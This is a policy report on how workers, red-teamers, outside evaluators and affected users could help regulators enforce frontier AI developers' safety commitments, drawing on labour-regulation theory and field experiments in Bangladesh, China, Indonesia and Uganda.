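# Involving workers and affected parties in enforcing AI developers' safety commitments

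## What AI developers have promised, and who checks

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call them frontier developers, though each law defines the term differently. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the severe dangers the company tests its models for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards it then applies. These dangers include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The frameworks are easy to read on the companies' websites, but it is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework, because the testing and most of the safeguards are out of public view. Regulators have the same difficulty, which raises the question of whether people closer to the work, or people the models harm, could help them.

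### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its first framework in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy centres on a table of four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems placed where they could carry out serious sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy also provides for Risk Reports on the company's models and for a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, so missing one is not a breach.

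The first row of the table does contain a commitment, which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections." ASL-3 is the company's name for a package of safeguards that includes classifiers, controls on the trusted users whom the company exempts from screening, and continual attempts to break the safeguards. The classifiers are separate programs that screen for dangerous content, and Anthropic promises to keep them at least as robust as its first generation. Anthropic may change the details if the replacements are at least as strong.

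Suppose a team retrains the classifier to stop blocking harmless chemistry questions, and the new version misses attacks that the old one caught. Or suppose the list of exempt users grows until nobody reviews it. Either change would break the promise, but an ordinary customer would notice little, except perhaps that the product refused fewer requests. The evidence would be in the company's access logs and in a comparison of the two classifiers, if anyone had run one.

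The lapses that have come to light are milder. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several from the framework's first year. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The second lapse matters more, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic itself found the lapses, judged that they all posed minimal risk, chose the remedies and announced the result. Its remedy for the late tests was to lengthen the interval to six months.

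Developers can also rewrite their promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that in the first version Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from what it wants the industry to do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but when promises change, anyone checking compliance first has to establish which version applied at the time.

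### What the law now requires

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California now requires them from large developers under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. It must also review the framework every year and publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

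The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It sets no minimum for any of them, so developers decide how much to commit to. Whatever a developer commits to in its framework is legally binding, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR.

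A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

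The Act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. It defines "catastrophic risk" as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even the theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A weakened classifier that nobody has yet exploited falls outside the definition, and the Act does not require developers to report a breach of the framework in itself.

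Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain-language sense, and according to a footnote, the company deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. Whether breaking a promise about classifiers would also breach the statute therefore depends partly on the contents of those frameworks. The ban on misleading statements could still apply, because it is not limited to those frameworks.

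Other states have built on the same approach. Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as close to SB 53 but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour limit for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further on checking developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't start until 2028.

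The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations for a model deployed in the EU. A Code of Practice spells out the Act's duties for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it; Meta declined and must show by other adequate means that it complies. As Kodama and Chen summarise the Code, signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office within deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. They must also have independent evaluators test each new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The European Commission was to begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

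### The White House Accord

At the US federal level, the main promises remain voluntary. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process by which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The process was confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it.

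On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment;
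- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes what it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committee, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

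These promises about who will check also have gaps. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), it is also unclear what happens to a company that does not comply. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The company hires the auditor, which reports to the company's board.

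### Four steps of enforcement

Enforcing any of these commitments takes four steps: noticing a breach, proving it, deciding what must change, and imposing a penalty. In the example of the weakened classifier, a regulator is better placed to take some of these steps than others.

Noticing a problem is the hardest part of enforcement for outsiders. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk, but neither would ordinarily mention that a classifier had got worse. SB 53 doesn't create an inspectorate or an audit programme. Officials could attack the public product themselves to see what gets through, but without the old classifier they would have nothing to compare the results with.

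To prove a breach, a regulator needs records and has to know which ones to ask for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests how varied these could be. An auditor might examine whether capability tests are valid and safeguards hold, the access controls, logs and incident response around the model, and release decisions and the means of overriding them. Nearly all of that evidence is inside the company. The European AI Office is better placed to obtain it than California's authorities. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, developers outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to test their models. Such requests still work best when someone already suspects a breach.

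Deciding what must change takes technical judgement, and an official would struggle to do it without advice from people who know the system. The company could restore the old classifier, retrain the new one, cut back the exemptions or withdraw the model until it had done one of these. SB 53 provides a civil penalty for breach of a framework but no procedure for ordering a particular repair.

Penalizing a developer is the part of enforcement that depends most on public authority, and the part where a regulator needs the least help. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so employees and users cannot impose it themselves. For a company just above the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A penalty of that size may not deter developers.

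### Who is in a position to see

Employees are closest to the evidence of whether a developer is keeping its commitments. The engineers who maintain a classifier know its test scores, evaluation staff know whether a test was rushed, and security staff can read the access logs. But few of them see all the evidence. Anthropic's security plans of October 2024 included clearance levels and compartments for sensitive material, and its current policy recommends strong internal compartments across the industry once AI can automate research. These are sensible precautions against spies and rogue insiders, but they also limit what employees can find out about other teams' work, so a broken commitment may be visible only to the few people responsible for it. Laws in California and the EU protect some insiders who report, as do company policies, but the terms differ.

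Contractors usually see less. Someone hired to label data or write test questions may notice that the instructions have changed without knowing which commitment the work supports.

Red-teamers, who may be staff, contractors or volunteers, try to make a model behave in dangerous or prohibited ways. If a method that once failed later works, they have good reason to suspect that a safeguard has weakened, but they may have no way to find out why.

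Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its compliance, but they can see only what the developer lets them see. The EU's Code sets a fairly generous standard, under which adequate access may include documentation, a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with most safeguards removed. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. With less than that, an evaluator may learn little more than a skilled red-teamer could.

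Affected users are people who use an AI system or are harmed by its use. They have no working relationship with the developer and don't see its records, but they see what the model does in ordinary life, in far more situations than any test covers. SB 53 lets them, like any member of the public, report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The Office may review these reports but doesn't have to, whereas it must review reports from developers.

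Regulators of factories, farms and building sites also depend on people who see what inspectors cannot, and have been working with such people for longer. In a complaint system, a worker can prompt an inspection by reporting a suspected violation. A joint safety committee is a standing body of workers and managers that reviews hazards and recommends or orders changes. Under co-enforcement, a regulator shares the work of finding and correcting violations with worker or community organisations over the long term.

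## Theory: what outside participants add to enforcement

Workers and outside groups can tell a regulator about breaches it would otherwise miss, and they can press it to act when it is reluctant. Deterrence theory explains why the information is valuable, and regulatory capture theory explains why a regulator might need the pressure.

### When breaking a commitment pays

On the standard account, a firm that cares only about money complies with a rule when the expected penalty is greater than the gain from breaking it, or *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. Legislators set the penalty, while outsiders mostly affect the chance of detection.

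Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA and the NLRA*, applied this condition to US labour law, including the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), which covers minimum wages and overtime. A typical repeat violator would have an incentive to comply only if it expected a chance of detection above 78%. The threshold is so high because the penalties are small compared with the gain. A violator that is caught pays, in total, about 1.3 times what it saved. The threshold drops to 44% if the firm also expects to pay liquidated damages, an extra sum that goes to the underpaid workers. Yet for some firms in high-risk sectors, the chance of a federal inspection may be as low as 2% a year, or about 10% over five years.

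By the same condition, if the chance of detection is 10%, SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation deters only breaches worth less than $100,000 to the developer. A developer at the Act's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $9.6 million a week. If skipping a test brought a release forward by a week, and the head start was worth an eighth of that week's revenue, the developer would gain $1.2 million. That is more than the maximum penalty for one violation, so the fine would not deter the breach even if better reporting made detection certain. A court could raise the total penalty by counting one lapse as several violations, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine.

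Companies also have reasons to comply that the formula leaves out. *New Approaches to Enforcing Labor Standards* (Fine, 2018) lists two besides money: firms don't want to compare badly with others in their industry, and some believe that complying is right. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) says that many firms break rules through ignorance or poor management. Anthropic's late evaluations, described above, look more like poor management than a calculated choice. In such cases a report can help even without a penalty, because managers may not know what has gone wrong.

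### Complaints and random checks

An invented example shows how much staff reports can help a regulator detect breaches. Suppose that in one year developers make 1,000 decisions covered by their safety frameworks, such as retraining a classifier or shortening a test, and that 50 of these break a commitment. Staff report 40% of the breaches, or 20 decisions. They also wrongly report 2% of the other 950, or 19 decisions. If the regulator inspects all 39 and its inspectors recognise every breach, it finds 20, compared with about two if it had picked 39 decisions at random.

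If fear of retaliation halves the true reports and leaves the mistaken ones unchanged, the regulator makes 29 inspections and finds 10 breaches.

| How the regulator chooses inspections | Inspections | Breaches found | Chance of finding a given breach | Largest gain that a $1 million penalty offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 39 | 20 | 40% | $400,000 |
| Staff reports, halved by fear | 29 | 10 | 20% | $200,000 |
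| At random | 39 | about 2 | 3.9% | $39,000 |

Complaint-triggered inspections find breaches at a higher rate than random ones whenever staff are more likely to report a breach than an innocent decision, so the reports need not be very accurate. If staff wrongly reported 10% of the innocent decisions, the regulator would have to carry out 115 inspections to find the same 20 breaches. Of those inspections, 17% would find a breach, compared with 5% of random checks, but the workload would roughly triple.

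The 40% is an average across all breaches, including the 30 that nobody reported. If enforcement relies only on complaints, those 30 have no chance of being detected, so no penalty, however large, deters them. They are also unlikely to be a random selection. Only two or three people will know about some of them, and a management that wanted to cheat would learn to commit breaches of that kind. Random checks find few breaches for the effort, but they give every breach some chance of detection.

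Random checks also measure how common breaches are, which complaints do badly. In the example, fear cuts the number of reports from 39 to 29 while the number of breaches stays at 50. A regulator that counted only reports might conclude that compliance had improved. This worry is realistic, since *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* reports that actual compliance explained relatively little of the variation in complaints across industries. Checking a random sample of 200 decisions would reveal about ten breaches on average, whether or not staff felt free to speak. But the regulator would need a complete list of decisions to sample from, and the developer would have to supply it.

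### Who pays for a report

An employee who reports a breach bears most of the cost, while everyone the safeguard protects shares the benefit. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reporting carries a one-in-ten risk of losing a job worth $300,000, so the expected cost is $30,000. If the repaired safeguard prevents $10 million of harm spread evenly over ten million people, the employee's share of the benefit is one dollar. If five employees know about the problem, each may wait for another to report it.

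The problem is familiar in low-wage work. Patel and Fisk, in *California Co-Enforcement Initiatives that Facilitate Worker Organizing*, quote San Francisco's labour standards office as observing that the workers most likely to suffer violations are less likely than others to report them. Many don't know the law, and many fear their employer. AI engineers are better paid and probably find new jobs more easily. But a cook who reports unpaid wages may recover them, while an engineer who reports a weakened classifier recovers nothing. Anonymity may not protect the engineer if only a few people could have known about the change.

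A lasting organisation can take on some of this burden. It can explain the law, combine several people's accounts and put its own name on the complaint. Fine and Gordon (2010), in *Strengthening Labor Standards Enforcement through Partnerships with Workers' Organizations*, make the case for such a role by comparing four "logics" of detection and enforcement, or ways of reasoning about how to find and correct violations. They argue that the strategies of most US labour inspectorates do not match the industries where violations persist. They propose giving unions and worker centres (community organisations that support low-wage workers) a formal, ongoing role in enforcement. The drafters of the Fair Labor Standards Act had proposed that those closest to the work should be partners of government, but nobody put the idea into practice.

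In a later article, *Enforcing Labor Standards in Partnership with Civil Society* (2017), Fine argues that labor agencies need more inspectors and better targeting, but that these are not enough. The US Department of Labor's Wage and Hour Division relied mainly on complaints for years, then moved towards strategic enforcement, in which the agency itself selects high-risk industries and focuses on the companies at the top of them. By the 2015 fiscal year, these investigations made up 46% of the total. Fine borrows a distinction from political science between "police patrols", in which investigators make regular rounds, and "fire alarms", which people on the spot set off. Targeting improves the patrols, but it doesn't give inspectors what workers know from being there every day.

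Fine considers a full-time investigator in every workplace too expensive and politically unfeasible. That is surely right for restaurants, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a government could afford to place an inspector at each one. Each inspector would still be one person among thousands of employees, and would depend on some of them to say which meetings to attend.

### Capture, and a third party at the table

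Better information achieves little if the regulator does nothing with it. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to put the interests of the firms it oversees ahead of the public's. Ayres and Braithwaite use a model from John Scholz to explain how this can happen. In the model, a firm has to reduce its sulphur pollution, and it can either comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them. The regulator can be flexible about details or insist on every one.

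| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves money by evading, whether the regulator is strict or flexible. The regulator likewise removes more sulphur by being strict, whether or not the firm complies. The result is 75 tons removed for $3 million, although cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million. They can do better if they expect to keep meeting. The regulator can then be flexible while the firm complies and strict when it doesn't, so the firm later loses what it gained by cheating.

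This works only if the regulator is willing to turn strict, and a long relationship with the firm can weaken that willingness. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a weight, α, that the regulator gives to the firm's interest, leaving 1 − α for the public's. Suppose that each 25 tons of sulphur removed is worth $1 million to the public. When the firm evades, turning strict gains the public $1 million and costs the firm $2 million. The regulator will do it only if (1 − α) × 1 > α × 2, so α must be below one third, and above that level the firm can evade indefinitely.

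Capture doesn't require bribery. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that officials, like most people, prefer a working life without constant conflict. They also cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, in which agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and recruited from that industry. These conditions also make capture easier. A regulator of frontier AI would meet at least the first two, and would probably have to hire from the developers to get people who understand the systems. The usual precautions are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but both make cooperation harder, and rotation would waste scarce expertise.

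Some sympathy for the firm is useful because it stops a regulator from making new demands of a company that has already solved the problem. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want to preserve cooperation but involve a third party. Under tripartism, a public interest group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. Their definition of a public interest group includes a trade union that defends its members' safety. In a unionised workplace, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report. If the inspector had no good reason for failing to act, the representative could bring the case. SB 53 would need amending to allow this, since it leaves such suits to the Attorney General.

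The third party makes capture more expensive. If *N* groups can each take the firm to court, the firm has to win over all of them as well as the regulator. If each costs the same to win over, the total cost is *N* + 1 times that of winning over the regulator alone, while the gain from evasion stays the same. A rival group, or a rival candidate within the group, can also replace a representative who has grown too friendly with the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some campaigners cannot be bought, and give the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as an example. But a small non-profit that relied on developers for grants or access to models might be much cheaper to win over than a government agency.

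A group may also obstruct for its own ends. Confrontation can attract members and donations even when a quiet settlement would have made people safer, and a union leader may hope to use a public fight to start a political career. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that excluding groups makes this behaviour worse. In their model, a group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying does best by attacking it every time. With the regulator's information, the group can tell honest firms from cheats and show its members real results. If it sues anyway, it has to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the firm and the regulator.

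That reply is plausible, but it depends on the group receiving full information. For AI developers, this might include the methods that testers used to get past a safeguard against biological weapons, which no government would give to an unvetted organisation. A group that received only a summary would be in partly the same position as an excluded group. The early evidence that Ayres and Braithwaite cite is also mixed. Scholz found that safety enforcement was less effective in US states where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, a much weaker form of involvement than tripartism offers, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Other studies suggested that worker representatives were more often weak or deferential than zealous. In *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical" and ask for practical trials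 to find out where it holds.

### Predictions to test

Research on workplaces and other regulated activities can test several predictions that follow from these arguments:

- Inspections that follow a complaint should find violations more often than inspections chosen at random. If the rates are similar, complaints carry little information.
- Where workers fear retaliation, complaints should fall without a matching fall in violations. Protection or the backing of an organisation should bring the complaints back.
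- Random inspections should uncover kinds of violation that seldom appear in complaints.
- More reporting should change firms' behaviour most where penalties are large compared with the gain from a breach, or where managers did not know about the problem.
- Groups with information, a seat in negotiations and the power to act should improve compliance more than groups that can only complain or give advice.
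- Groups that regulators shut out should be more confrontational than groups with a formal role. If those with a formal role are just as confrontational, or rarely use their powers at all, the case for tripartism is weaker.

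## Field experiments on committees, public complaints and community monitoring

Researchers have tested some of these predictions in randomised trials, which assign workplaces, firms or villages at random to receive an intervention or go without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the intervention. Without random assignment, a researcher who finds fewer accidents in factories with safety committees can't easily tell whether the committees helped or careful firms were more likely to set them up. The trials covered garment factories, polluting plants, village roads and rural clinics, where problems are common enough to count within a year or so. None involved an AI developer or measured rare catastrophic harm.

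### Safety committees with buyers behind them

In 2013 the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 workers. A few months later the government amended its labour law to require a joint safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers, in every factory with 50 or more workers. Each committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, recommend improvements and investigate accidents. Factory owners resisted this because they saw it as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

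A group of foreign buyers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, undertook to enforce the law instead. Its members were 29 retailers and clothing brands, including Walmart, Target and Gap. Several US retailers had formed it after refusing to sign the Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement with unions. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with the Alliance to randomise the order in which 84 of its supplier factories, with nearly 92,000 workers, entered its committee programme. The first 41 entered during the study, and the other 43 served as the comparison group and had to join afterwards.

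Enforcement began with two days of training for two worker members and two management members of each committee. The committee then wrote an action plan, which senior managers signed and the Alliance approved. For the next six months, the factory had to email evidence within two or three days of each activity in the plan. The Alliance checked this evidence by phone, email and site visits, some of them unannounced. A factory that repeatedly sent nothing moved towards suspension, which would make it lose the business of all 29 buyers. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended 179 factories across all its programmes in its five and a half years.

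About five months after their first visit, Boudreau's team found that compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories differ from one another) higher in the programme factories. The clearest change was in risk assessments, which 56% of the programme committees had carried out, compared with 15% of the others. An index of safety conditions and awareness, based partly on an assessor's factory-floor checklist of items such as machine guards and protective equipment, rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. The team detected no harm to wages, employment or productivity.

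Injuries were harder to interpret, because a good committee may encourage workers to report accidents they would once have kept quiet about. Boudreau therefore compared several records. Visits to factory clinics fell by 15–16% in the 62 factories with usable logs, though the evidence for this drop is weaker. Officially recorded injuries rose by about 25%. That rise could be due to chance, but it came entirely from minor injuries, as one would expect if people were reporting more. A regulator that ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they reported could likewise mistake more open companies for more dangerous ones.

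The effects depended heavily on management. Boudreau divided the factories by how often managers had held production meetings with workers before the programme. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the half with more frequent meetings but by only 0.08 in the other half. Safety seemed to follow the same pattern (0.23 against 0.06), but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. In the poorly managed factories, workers' job satisfaction and well-being declined at first. Boudreau tentatively suggests that the programme showed these workers that their employer was unwilling or unable to work with them.

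Three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the programme factories were still ahead on compliance by about the same margin. Their lead on safety had shrunk to 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size. The comparison factories had also improved, perhaps because their managers expected to join the programme, and this may partly explain the smaller lead.

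By the research team's second visit, 36 factories had taken part in the programme. In 13 of them, the committee had never assessed the risks, although the Alliance's records listed the assessment as done. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. An outside body that checks an AI developer mainly through documents the developer supplies could be misled in the same way.

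The committees also had no measurable effect on structural repairs to the buildings, many of which needed large investments. No worker died at any of the factories during the study, so it cannot show whether committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza. It also cannot show what committees achieve without a powerful customer's backing. They may achieve little, since nearly all the comparison factories had a committee on paper but few of those committees had done a risk assessment.

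### Complaints in private and in public

The Alliance struggled to find out what was happening inside the factories, whereas Chinese environmental regulators could easily track emissions from the country's largest polluters. Automatic monitors record hourly emissions at 24,620 major plants, and officials and the public can see the readings online in real time. About a third of the plants still broke a pollution standard in 2019.

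In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), staff at two environmental bureaux said political leaders pressed them not to let regulation hurt production or jobs, which gave local officials a reason to leave violations alone. But a protest over pollution could end an official's career. The paper's eight-month experiment in 2020 tested whether complaints from citizens would change how officials weighed these pressures. The regulators already had the emissions data, so the only new information in the complaints was that someone objected.

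The experiment assigned each plant to one of three groups. When a plant in the first group broke a standard, the researchers did nothing. For the second and largest group, a volunteer complained privately, either to the local regulator (by direct message, website or hotline) or to the firm by phone. For the third group, a volunteer complained publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the regulator's account. The private and public complaints had much the same wording.

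Plants in the first group broke a standard on 0.94% of days, or about 3.4 days a year. Private complaints cut that rate by 24%, to about 2.6 days, and public complaints by 62%, to about 1.3 days. Public complaints also lowered the average concentrations of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and of organic pollution in their waste water by 3.7%. Private complaints had no clear effect on either. Sending a private complaint to the regulator rather than to the firm made no detectable difference.

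To find out why publicity mattered, Buntaine and colleagues hired a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to each of half the public posts, chosen at random. The other posts averaged fewer than one. The added likes and shares raised the chance that the regulator replied from 15.5% to about 22%, and made a documented inspection over 60% more likely. The posts did not lead other citizens to file more complaints, so officials seem to have acted on the risk that anger might spread. Officials nearer the end of a five-year term, when most promotions happen, responded more strongly.

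This finding is worrying if regulators are meant to concentrate on the worst dangers. The officials responded to popularity that the researchers had bought, and even genuine public attention may not go to the most serious violations. A chatbot's offensive remark would probably be shared more than a small drop in the score of a classifier that screens for biological weapons. AI developers also don't publish data comparable to the hourly readings from Chinese smokestacks.

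Complaints could also do harm if they led a regulator with a fixed staff to neglect the plants that nobody complained about, which might then pollute more. Buntaine and colleagues tested for this by varying the share of plants open to complaints, which was 95% in 60% of cities and 70% in the rest. If complaints were diverting inspectors, the plants exempt from complaints should have done worse in the cities with the higher share.

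Violations at the exempt plants were about the same in both sets of cities. Among the plants open to complaints, violations were about 20% less common in the cities with the higher share, and sulphur dioxide in the air of those cities was about 3.5% lower. Both results are only marginally significant, but they suggest that some firms behaved better because they saw more scrutiny around them.

Two features of the trial limit how far its results apply to other regulators. Every city received some complaints, so the trial compared many complaints with slightly more. The volunteers also filed only 2,941 complaints across 333 cities, about nine per city, while other citizens filed more than 270,000 pollution complaints in the same period. An extra 1% was unlikely to overwhelm regulators, but a new AI regulator with a handful of technical staff might have to drop other work to deal with a sudden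 rush of reports.

### Government audits and village meetings

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared official inspection with monitoring by ordinary people in one experiment across 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with government money. In each village, a local team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for its spending at three village meetings. Team members could steal by claiming for more rock or sand than they used, or for wages they never paid.

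Before construction began, Olken's staff told 283 of the villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors were to read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Separately, Olken tried to strengthen the villagers' own monitoring. In about a third of the villages, his team gave out 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting, because people in Java consider it rude to attend uninvited and the village head normally decides whom to invite. Another third received the same invitations with an anonymous comment form attached. Research staff collected the forms from sealed boxes and summarised them at the meeting.

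Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from each one to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors also collected local prices and asked workers what they had been paid. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village reported spending. On average, about 24% of the money was missing. The table shows how much each treatment changed the missing share, in percentage points.

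| Treatment | Whole road | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

Of these estimates, only the effects of audits on the whole road and of invitations on labour can be reasonably distinguished from chance. The audits cut missing spending from about 28% to 19%. Most of this reduction came from deterrence, since the engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already been audited once did no better than those still waiting. Olken estimates that the audits' benefits to society exceeded their costs by about $245 per village.

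The invitations increased attendance by about 40%, and villagers were more likely to bring up possible corruption. But only about 3% of meetings led to a serious step, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, and the comment forms raised that figure by only 1.5 percentage points.

Labour was the exception, which Olken explains by the free-rider problem. A common way to steal wages was to persuade villagers to work unpaid and then bill the project for their time. A worker who exposed this could hope to recover his own pay. Stolen gravel shortens the life of the road, but the whole village shares that loss, so each person has little reason to start a quarrel over it. Villagers do seem to have known something about corruption in materials, since their suspicions tracked inflated prices for materials but had almost no relation to missing wages.

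The comment forms worked better when village officials had no part in handing them out. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method of estimation, where schoolchildren took the forms home, but did not fall where neighbourhood heads distributed them. The forms distributed by the heads also came back more favourable, although more money was missing in those villages. Olken concludes that the heads steered the forms towards people who were likely to approve. An internal reporting line at an AI company could have the same weakness if the managers responsible for a safeguard also decided who was asked about it.

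Even where an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that would not support a prosecution. Most officials who were caught therefore faced little more than embarrassment. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Some corruption may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check, since relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Olken's auditors came from a government agency and reported to the public, which made them more independent than the company-hired auditors of the White House Accord.

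Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-analysed Olken's data and reached a more favourable view of participation. They found that the invitations and forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages where an audit was not certain. Where an audit was certain, the effect vanished, and people were less likely to attend meetings, speak or raise problems. Each comparison uses only about half the villages, so these estimates are less reliable than Olken's averages. If they are right, people may stop monitoring once they believe that professionals are doing it. A scheme that combined audits of AI developers with reports from staff would have to make clear to staff that the auditors still needed their reports.

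### The Ugandan clinics

The most striking success for community monitoring came from a trial in rural Uganda that gave nobody new powers. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied public health clinics in 50 communities. Local non-governmental organisations held two rounds of village meetings and encouraged residents to hold their clinic to account. Björkman and Svensson also gave residents figures comparing the clinic with other providers and the government's standard. Villagers and clinic staff met and drew up a joint plan for improvement.

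A year later, the communities were doing more monitoring and the health workers appeared to be working harder. Deaths among children under five were 33% lower than in the comparison communities, according to the lecture slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* reports that a later study found the benefits lasted at least four years. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira re-examined the original data in *Power to the people?* and largely supported the findings, so a simple calculation error is unlikely to explain them.

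Other researchers did not reproduce these results when they tested a similar programme on a larger scale. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019), in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, modelled their trial closely on the first one but covered 376 health centres in 16 districts and surveyed more than 14,000 households. They found modest improvements in treatment quality and patient satisfaction, but people did not use the clinics more and child mortality did not fall. The final version, *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (2026), also reports no increase in villagers' pressure on staff to do better, which the programme depended on.

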